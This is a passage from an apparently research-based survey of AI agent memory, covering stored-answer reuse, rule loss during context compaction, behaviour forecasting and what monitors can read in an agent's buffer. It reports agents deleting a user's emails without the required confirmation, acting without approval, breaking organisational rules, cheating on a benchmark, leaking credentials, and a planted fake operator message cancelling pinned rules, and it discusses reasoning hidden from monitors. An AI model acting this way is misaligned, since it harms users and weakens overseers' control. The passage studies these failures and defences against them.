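A stored answer saves the most when it replaces a long series of steps, but the agent then no longer sees the facts behind it. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, ask when this is worth the risk. Suppose working out an answer takes *m* steps and succeeds with probability *a*. Reading a stored answer takes one step, and the answer is right with probability *r*. If a wrong answer costs as much as *L* steps, the expected costs are *m* + *L*(1 − *a*) for doing the work and 1 + *L*(1 − *r*) for reading the answer. Reading is cheaper when

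$$r > a - \frac{m-1}{L}$$

Suppose redoing the work takes four steps and gives the right answer 95% of the time. If an error adds 60 steps, reusing the stored answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% reliable. If an error adds 3,000 steps, the threshold rises to 94.9%, almost the same reliability as redoing the work.

Many systems judge a stored entry by counting its successes and failures equally. That works badly when only some of the underlying facts change. Suppose an entry's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. If each failure adds one to a suspicion score and each success subtracts one, the score still tends to fall, by 0.5 per use. Zhou and colleagues show that a failure should instead count for

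$$\frac{\ln(0.25/0.05)}{\ln(0.95/0.75)} \approx 6.8$$

successes. With a weight of seven, the score tends to fall by 0.6 per use before the change and to rise by 1.0 after it, so the system can notice.

Their full method also tests each stored answer before relying on it. The agent keeps doing the work while a program compares the agent's results with the stored answer. The system switches to the stored answer only once that answer has proved worthwhile. If the system detects that the facts have changed, it discards the answer and restarts the test.

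They tried this on streams of 200,000 questions about a knowledge base whose facts changed over time. Each question needed two to four linked facts. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Correct | Model calls per question | Outdated answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the work | 37.9% | 3.26 | 0 |
| Store the answer, never retire it | 53.4% | 1.45 | 1,290 |
| Store the answer, count votes equally | 61.3% | 1.75 | 967 |
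| Full method, told of every change | 64.8% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Full method, told of no changes | 65.0% | 2.52 | 70 |
| Store the lookup path, never retire it | 63.9% | 1.45 | 95 |

Working out each answer without using a stored one scored lowest because the small model often chose a wrong link, whereas the stored answers came from paths that a program had verified. The full method gave far fewer outdated answers than the vote counter but needed about 45% more model calls.

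For the last row, the system stored the path to the answer and followed it again through the current data each time. This cut outdated answers from 1,290 to 95 without any extra model calls. The supplier agent could similarly store the address of a price and have a program fetch the current value.

Caution about using stored answers can also lower accuracy. In a test on real changes to Wikidata, a typical set of answers changed by only a few percent a year. Equal vote counting let through three times as many outdated answers as a version of the full method that ignored announced changes when retiring answers. Equal vote counting was still 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because it used helpful stored answers sooner.

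Testing an entry also takes many uses. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, a system needs about 32 checked uses to tell a 95% reliable answer from an 80% reliable one at a 5% risk of error. If it checks one use in ten, the entry must be used about 320 times. An answer in a shared store that gets the same questions every day could reach that number, but a price that a supplier agent reads once or twice could not.

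An agent has to decide case by case whether to check a stored result, and it should check against the source. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and can make it worse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models checked their own work less often when the prompt contained extra context. When told to recheck the same reasoning, they made more corrections if the extra context was removed.

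The inequality gives a rough rule for when to reopen a page. Suppose reopening adds one step and always gives the right price. A stored price that is 98% reliable is then good enough if an error would add fewer than 50 steps. The agent can compare suppliers from its notes and reopen only the chosen supplier's page before it places the order, which takes one step and 2,000 tokens instead of 20 steps and 40,000 tokens. This would catch a chosen price that was recorded as too low or had since gone up, but it would miss a better offer that the agent had recorded as too expensive.

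## What is lost when the buffer is summarised?

An agent that doubts a stored price can reopen the supplier's page, but it often has nowhere to look up a lost instruction. Suppose the buyer starts by telling the supplier agent, "Don't email any supplier until I've approved the shortlist." This is a constraint (an instruction about what the agent must not do or how it must work), and it exists only in the conversation. Later the harness replaces the conversation with a summary: "12 of 20 suppliers checked. Next: get a delivered price from supplier 7." The agent can continue from this summary, but the constraint is missing and the obvious next step is to email supplier 7.

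### Why summaries favour progress

A harness prompts the model for a summary so that the agent can continue its task. Salle and colleagues found that compaction had little effect on most coding agents' scores, and they suggest that the model keeps what the next steps require because the summary is meant for continuing the task. An agent needs its goal and a list of finished work to continue, but it can carry on after losing a rule and may then do something the user has forbidden. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Missing Boundary* that a summary of what is done and what remains can seem complete even when it omits what the agent must not do.

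Coding agents can recover their progress by rereading their files, but a file that the user said to leave alone looks like any other file. If the summary omits that instruction, the agent has no other record of it.

Explicitly asking for constraints in the summary helps only partly. Salle and colleagues prompted for constraints that should persist, but the summaries still dropped many of them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a similar request to Anthropic's standard summary prompt. On long chats, the share of rules that survived rose from 1% to 25% with one open model and from 3% to 38% with another.

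### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent called OpenClaw that was sorting her email. Goldman (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. On her real inbox, it deleted messages without the confirmation she had told it to get, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

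Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction." She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, but said she hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. This is one person's account of one run, so it can't establish that the summary caused the deletions.

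Wang and colleagues re-created the situation 100 times. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b and had tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent then received a scripted message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions.

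The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. Only 25 summaries included the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the loss of the rule explains many of the deletions. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicted with the rule.

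### Rule-breaking after one summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the same effect across nine tasks and seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the agent was asked to do something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so scoring did not rely on another model.

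The study ran 1,323 episodes, 189 in each of seven conditions. Agents never broke a rule when they had the full history in view. After a single compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes.

The models differed widely around the 30% average. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one in 4% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each in 59%. Chen notes that DeepSeek broke the rule more often after losing it than when it was never given the rule (37%), but each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

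The kind of rule mattered as well:

| Forbidden action | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | 67 points |
| Emailing someone outside the company | 62 points |
| Sending a status report by email | 43 points |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 points |
| Working outside the approved cloud region | 33 points |
| Deleting a production database | 14 points |
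| Reading a secret login key | 10 points |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | 0 points |
| Turning off audit logging | 0 points |

The top five are ordinary actions that only this organisation forbids. Models often refuse the bottom four without being told to, because their training discourages those actions. A safety test that covers only actions discouraged by training could therefore miss most of the problem.

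Chen had a separate model check which summaries still contained the rule, to test whether its absence explained the violations. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These counts cover five of the models and include some episodes with hostile text planted in the agent's history, because such text can also cause a summary to drop a rule. In a further check of 81 compaction episodes by three judging models, the violation rates were 0% and 40%, respectively.

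Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into that summary. The length of the history evidently did not cause the violations.

Shorter summaries lost more rules. As the word limit on summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% figure is not an estimate for harnesses that allow long summaries.

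In another test, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it. These are the violation rates on the five organisational rules, with 15 runs per cell:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its summaries. GLM broke the rule in about half the runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek rarely broke it when working from GLM's. Chen attributes the failures to the summariser rather than the agent. That is mostly right, but the agent makes some difference, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both had DeepSeek's summaries.

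### When a missing rule leads to harm

An agent without a rule does no damage if it never has the chance to break it. Ying and colleagues separated these conditions in a simulator with 16 kinds of office and technical work, from scheduling meetings to restoring databases. They varied whether the agent's context contained the rules and whether the forbidden action was possible. The agent could always finish the job legitimately. They counted a violation only if the action took effect:

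| Rules in context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

Each row covers 300 runs with five models. Telling the agent that time was short had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the action was possible.

In one task, the agent had to prepare to return a failing service to its previous version, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the need for approval, and the agent made the change without waiting. When the missing sentence was restored, the agent waited for approval.

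Ying and colleagues then tested whether summarising was harmful in itself, using four tasks on which violations had been common. Agents committed no violations when given either the full history or a summary that included the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, they committed violations in 87% of runs. The experimenters removed the rules on purpose, so this figure does not measure how often summaries lose them.

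### Losses over many summaries

A long job may need many compactions, and the risk of losing a rule compounds with each one, as the risk of a wrong entry does. If a summariser keeps a rule 90% of the time and no one restates it, the rule will be gone after ten rounds in about 65% of cases.

Salle and colleagues measured such losses on the program-rebuilding tasks in ProgramBench, where three rules against cheating forbid copying the original program, forbid using the internet, and require an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. An automatic judge counted the omissions, and a person who checked 110 of the summaries largely agreed with it but found it slightly too generous.

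Differences between models account for much of this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, with 80% of its summaries containing none of the rules. Opus also compacted less often, so the averages for later summaries come mostly from the models that omit more rules. This makes the rise look steeper than it would for any one model.

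Some agents cheated on this benchmark, but they began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested repeated compaction on instruction files that software developers wrote for their agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shortened 20 sets of these files using the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The target in each round was to halve the text, and the prompt included an instruction to keep the safety rules. After one round, 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained.

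Even in a single round, shorter summaries kept fewer rules. Sonnet kept 39% of the rules when it cut the text to a quarter of its length and 24% when it cut it to a tenth. Zerhoudi and colleagues trimmed any summary that exceeded its limit before scoring it, so some of the missing rules may have been in the trimmed text.

Chen's agents also broke more rules with repeated compaction. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

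### Why estimates range from 17% to 81%

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. They found 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. With a judge model from a different family, the figure was 75.5%.

Many of these instructions described the product, such as a button to add or a warning to display, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. About 64% of the instructions that count as constraints here survived.

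Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of constraints, an unweighted average of 24 results ranging from 0% to 98%. Six of the results come from simple methods that keep the last five turns or delete less informative words, and those methods kept almost no constraints. Three smaller open models kept 9% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%.

The test was also demanding. In most cases, the user stated the rule once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and the method reduced that history to a few hundred tokens. The rule often had nothing to do with the surrounding work. Many of the chat histories combined over 100 separate conversations, whereas a real coding session usually concerns one project.

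On histories of tool use, the better open-model summariser kept more of the rules that were stated later: 36% of those at the start, 57% of those halfway through and 80% of those in the last message. When the history was only 10,000 tokens long, about 90% of rules survived. In one comparison, calling a rule important raised survival from 24% to 38%.

Artificial histories do not fully explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real requests to fix software, using the full records of the agents that worked on them, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Summariser quality probably accounts for part of the gap, because this test used small open models as summarisers while the coding sessions used Claude Code. No study has run the same summariser on both sets.

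### Keeping rules outside the summary

A harness can avoid these losses with a method Chen calls constraint pinning. It stores each rule outside the text it summarises, puts the rule back word for word after every compaction, and checks that the rule is there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in any of the 189 episodes.

The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. If the supplier agent carried a rule of that length through all 20 steps, it would read about 940 extra tokens, or 1.4% of the 65,600 it reads when it works from notes. Pinning also did not make agents refuse permitted actions. They completed 99% of these actions with the rule pinned and 90% with the full history in view.

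An operator who knows the rules in advance can often put them in the standing instructions, which many harnesses leave out of compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the standing instructions. It increased them by 50 points when the rule came from the user during the conversation, by 45 when it came from a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool result. Storing a rule in memory is therefore not enough if the agent reads it once and the harness then summarises that part of the history.

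When users give rules in conversation, the harness has to recognise them. Wang and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness placed after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. When they then asked an agent to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the agent chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with both the summary and the list.

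With the full history, the model chose correctly only 59% to 71% of the time. Summarising the history as a list worked better, probably because the list put the rules next to the question instead of 100,000 tokens earlier.

The list can still miss rules. It captured 97% of preferences but only 88% of rules about actions, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf. Rules that look like plain facts are even harder to catch. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out certain drugs but contains no word like "never" or "must". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a model recognised 62% of safety rules phrased this way when asked to sort sentences by type, and 90% when asked instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe.

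Their own system pins rules and procedures by type, and it kept 96% of the rules over five rounds. But that score covers only the rules the system's classifier recognised, not the ones it missed. Pinned text can also outgrow the space available. In files with an unusually high share of rules and procedures, the system flagged 28% of cases as impossible to shorten safely.

Rules also change, but Wang and colleagues' list only grows, so the instruction not to email suppliers stays on it even after the buyer approves the shortlist. The agent then has to work out that the condition has been met, and the message giving approval may itself disappear in the next summary. If a harness lets later messages cancel pinned rules, a false message may cancel them too, because the agent can't always tell who wrote it. When Chen added a false message, supposedly from the operator, saying that it replaced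 the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Telling the agent that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced violations only to 10%.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes collecting rules only from trusted user messages, before the agent reads any outside material. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every rule, and the harness blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. A text search can't do this check, because the summary may express a rule in different words. The extra model call adds cost, and the checking model can make mistakes.

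An agent can break a rule even when the rule is present and correct, as the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show. For actions that are hard to undo, the harness can block the forbidden action until the user approves it. Ying and colleagues saw no violations when the harness did this, even when the agent had lost its rules. An email program could block its delete command in this way, but there is no equivalent block for an instruction like "keep the changes small".

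## Can stored contents predict what the agent will do?

The contents of the supplier agent's buffer are relevant to predicting its behavior, but they aren't enough on their own to predict which supplier it will choose, whether it would make the same choice if it ran again, or how often agents like it will email a supplier without permission.

### Forecasting the next action

When an agent retrieves a record of an earlier task that closely resembles its new one, its output tends to resemble the output stored in that record. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

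The study covered three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four earlier questions with their code. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, using one earlier situation. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic, using three earlier cases. All the records come from earlier tasks, so the results may not apply to facts the agent stores during a task, such as supplier 7's price.

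For EHRAgent, a program compared the meaning of the new question with that of the retrieved ones, and a plagiarism detector compared the new code with the stored code. In all three agents, average output similarity rose with average input similarity. Xiong and colleagues show this in plots of running averages and give no correlation coefficient, so the results do not show how often a prediction based on the retrieved record would be correct.

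Similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers, so the outputs could match even if the agent ignored its records. But another test shows that the records matter. When experimenters gave AgentDriver the same retrieved situations but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, it immediately performed better. When the agent stored every path it produced, the gap between using its own paths and using correct ones widened over time, because it copied its errors and then stored the copies.

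What the agent stores therefore has a large effect on how well it does later. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed successfully:

| What the agent stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial 100 to 180 records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
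| Same, with unhelpful records deleted | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The deletion rule removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. The rule needs a reliable judge of those results. When they were judged by a model instead of checked against the known answers, deletion lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%.

The deleted records also show a limit of experience following. In EHRAgent, the questions in deleted records were about as similar to new questions as those in kept records, but the agent's new code resembled the code in deleted records much less than the code in kept ones. A forecaster should therefore check both how well a record matches the new task and how closely the agent has followed that record in the past.

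Stored facts can also be poor predictors of an agent's actions within a single task. In the file-lock experiments by Mouseli and Moayedi, an agent with an accurate table of the locks did not always issue a safe command, and swapping its reasoning redirected its actions.

### Forecasting how often a rule will be broken

A failure rate can be easier to forecast than a single action. Let *s* be the share of summaries that keep a rule, and let *v* be the violation rate when the summary keeps or loses it:

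$$V = s\,v_{\text{kept}} + (1-s)\,v_{\text{lost}}$$

In the tests by Chen described earlier, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it and broke it 38% of the time when the summary lost it. Those rates give the following forecasts for the test that varied the length of the summary:

| Summaries that kept the rule | Forecast violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5% | 7% |
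| 23% | 29% | 28% |

The 38% comes from a somewhat different set of episodes. A simpler keyword check on all seven models gave violation rates of 1% with the rule and 43% without it. Forecasts based on those rates would be 6% and 33%, so the choice of episodes and scoring method changes the forecast by a few points.

The re-creation of the deleted inbox by Wang, Zhang and colleagues provides an independent check on the formula. Their summaries omitted the rule in 75 of 100 sessions. Using Chen's 38%, the formula predicts deletions in about 29 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 30. Some of this agreement is luck, since the model and the rule differed from Chen's and the agent also deleted emails in two sessions where the summary had kept the rule.

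The pooled rate of 38% is a poor predictor for individual models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's violation rate rose from 20% to 65% as summaries got shorter. A formula that uses the pooled rate could not predict 65%, even if every summary lost the rule.

Chen also ended every session with a request for the forbidden action. If only one real session in 20 contains such a request and 77% of summaries lose the rule, the expected violation rate is 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.38, or about 1.5% of sessions. An operator needs to estimate how often such requests occur as well as how often summaries lose the rule.

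### How much repeated runs differ

The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this with 15 models on the 165 GAIA questions in its validation set and 26 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. If *p̂*ₜ is the share of successful runs on task *t* and *T* is the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

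$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task would score close to 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs, chance agreement raises the score, so an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would average 0.2 even though its true consistency is zero.

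Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents repeated their mix of actions much more closely than the order of those actions. It may therefore be easier to predict that the supplier agent will open pages and write entries than which page it will open next.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether, for example, tasks rated 80 succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones, using the AUROC score described earlier. A model that succeeds 70% of the time and rates every task 70 is perfectly calibrated, but users can't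 decide which results to check from its ratings. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

Coding agents also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences.

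One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If its chance of success were 34.4% on every task, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The tasks must therefore differ widely in difficulty, so the average is a poor forecast for any one of them. On about 37% of tasks, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

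Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In an agent with a buffer, an early difference could change what the agent writes down and so what it reads later. They did not test this, because their agents kept the full history and never compacted it. Rabanser and colleagues list the drift of an agent's stored state as an open research question.

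### Memory can make choices more regular

*MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of memory affects an agent's choices within a single task. Three models ran 25 psychological tasks, including gambling games and memory tests, with memory cleared between runs. The agent saw either no record of its earlier turns, all of them, the last six, the six most similar to the current situation, or summaries of earlier events followed by recent records in full.

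Cao and colleagues compared each form of memory with no memory, for each model and each of the 17 tasks that have a defined best choice. Performance improved in 149 of the 204 comparisons, fell in 45 and stayed the same in 10. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 73% of the time, even though the experimenters changed only the memory.

The best form of memory varied with the task and the model. In a task where the agent learned the odds of risky options from experience, the full history beat the last six records by 10.9 percentage points. In the N-back task, where the agent must say whether an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier, the last six records beat the six most similar ones by 3.3 points. The agent needs the items in order, which a similarity search can lose.

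Cao and colleagues also measured how predictable the choices were for two of the models, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives to action *a*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain to choose one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Memory reduced entropy by 0.10 to 0.19 per decision. With two options, a reduction of 0.15 is like going from a 50–50 choice to about 77–23.

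An agent's choices can be predictable without being correct. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" on 96.3% of N-back trials, which made its answers easy to predict, but its accuracy was 49.7% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. With the full history, its accuracy rose to 77.5%.

### What a forecast needs

In the notation used earlier, the model chooses an action from the task *g*, the buffer *m*ₜ and the recent history *h*ₜ. If the agent reads only part of the buffer, let *R* be the rule that selects that part. The probability of an action is then

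$$P(a_t) = \pi\big(a_t \mid g,\ R(m_t, g, h_t),\ h_t\big)$$

A forecast therefore needs four things: the model, the harness, the buffer's contents and the rule for reading them.

The same amount of stored text can help one model and hinder another, as the tests with different numbers of guidelines showed. Changing the harness can affect performance as much as switching to a new model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

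Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to test which rankings would hold up under new test conditions. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three harnesses. A test result is therefore much better evidence about the same model in the same harness than about that model in a different one.

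Whether a memory buffer helps or harms an agent can depend on what it contains. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) had a simulated driving agent store records from eight practice episodes and then merge onto a highway in 100 test episodes. With one set of practice records, the agent avoided a collision 67% and 66% of the time when using two memory systems that retrieved similar situations, compared with 51% without memory.

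Jia and Li then repeated the test with other practice episodes, for ten sets in all. The first set was the best of the ten. Each system beat the agent without memory on only one set and did significantly worse on five. On average, memory lowered the success rate by about 20 points. The model, harness and reading rule stayed the same, so the differences between sets came from the records.

Testing an agent with several buffers may still not show how it will behave with others. In another version, a model condensed the practice episodes into at most eight rules, which the agent saw at every decision. The agent avoided collisions 97% to 98% of the time with rules from five sets of practice episodes, but 3% to 98% of the time with rules from five new sets.

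Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, and cautious behavior scores higher on them. A 15-token instruction to be careful raised the rate to 98%, and irrelevant text about as long as the records raised it to as much as 80%. Anyone predicting what the agent will do therefore has to consider everything the harness adds to the prompt, including text unrelated to the task.

The reading rule determines which stored facts can affect the next action. Suppose the supplier agent has stored a note that supplier 7's price excludes the bracket, but its search for "cheapest price" doesn't return that note. Someone who had read the whole store would expect the agent to add the cost of the bracket, but the agent would compare the prices without adding it.

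### Why a test with an empty buffer can mislead

After weeks of use, an agent reads stored text that did not exist when its developers tested it with an empty buffer. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that most memory benchmarks test an agent at one point in time, whereas operators replace a working agent's model and clear or move its stored memory.

Counting failures over time does not isolate the effect of memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations, such as disclosing private information, accumulated with and without memory because the messages became more frequent and more sensitive as the company declined.

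In one study, researchers saved copies of an agent's memory as it grew and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The agent could read the memory but not add to it during the test. The researchers counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent answered the same request safely without memory and the unsafe content came from what it had retrieved.

In simulated offices for a medical practice and a university registrar, violation rates generally rose as the memory grew. They reached about 30% to 50% in systems that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in a system that favoured recent ones. The experimenters chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot test, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the rise, so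 the accumulated content was the main cause.

In one example, which involved no attacker, the memory system had read two authorised emails offering severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. With an empty memory, it would have had no range from which to invent a figure.

Unrelated text can also make an agent less careful with a stored note. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents 20 tasks in which following a stored note could expose login credentials. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work to the memory. Exposures increased in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on another platform, SecLaw. With 20 tasks, those rates amount to two failures and six, so chance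 may explain some of the difference.

A developer can do the same with a working agent by copying its buffer, running fixed requests against the copy and repeating the test as the buffer grows. The entries the agent retrieves can also be used to predict a violation before it replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a program that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office. However, judging from its combined scores for missed violations and false alarms, only about half of its warnings were correct in the medical office and about 40% in the registrar's.

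## What can a monitor learn from the buffer, and what does it miss?

A monitor (a person or program that watches an agent for signs of failure or misconduct) can read the whole buffer, while Al-Tawaha and colleagues' program checked only the retrieved entries.

This takes little reading, since the supplier agent adds only 40 tokens to its buffer at each step.

Some information also has to pass through the buffer. Once the harness has cleared supplier 2's page, the agent can use that supplier's price only if it wrote the price down or opens the page again. In the notation used earlier, with *o*_old for the cleared results,

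$$P(a_t \mid g, m_t, h_t, o_{\text{old}}) = P(a_t \mid g, m_t, h_t)$$

For a given task, buffer and visible history, the cleared results have no further effect on the action. The equation assumes that the model receives only this text, which is true of most agents today but not all.

### Reasoning that never passes through text

The model also does work between reading its notes and writing new ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much it can do without producing readable text. The paper treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and marks the points where the model produces readable text. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between those points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs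 the same computation.

The measure counts only operations that must happen one after another. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, which gives a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which adds 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which adds 3, for a total of 9.

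For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in context. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20, so a longer window hardly increases the amount of hidden reasoning the model can do.

The depth count restarts whenever the model writes a token that people can read, so a text buffer doesn't change the depth, however many steps the agent takes. If the buffer instead stores the model's internal numbers, the agent can read them, process them and write them back. Each round lengthens the chain of operations, and the depth has no limit if the number of rounds is unlimited. An agent using Gemma 3 27B that completed one round per step could build a chain of about 233,000 operations in 20 steps.

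What a monitor can learn from the buffer depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training a model. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human writing or other media that people understand. Developers must also not have added tokens without human meanings, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Text memories, summaries and messages between agents all count as readable under this rule.

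A model's measured depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate work counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and at dozens of times that of the Gemma 4 model if they don't.

Sheffield and colleagues' rule also deliberately counts a model's text as readable even if ordinary training gradually garbles it. A low depth therefore shows that the agent's notes are in a form people could in principle read, but someone still has to check that they make sense.

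### How readable the reasoning has stayed

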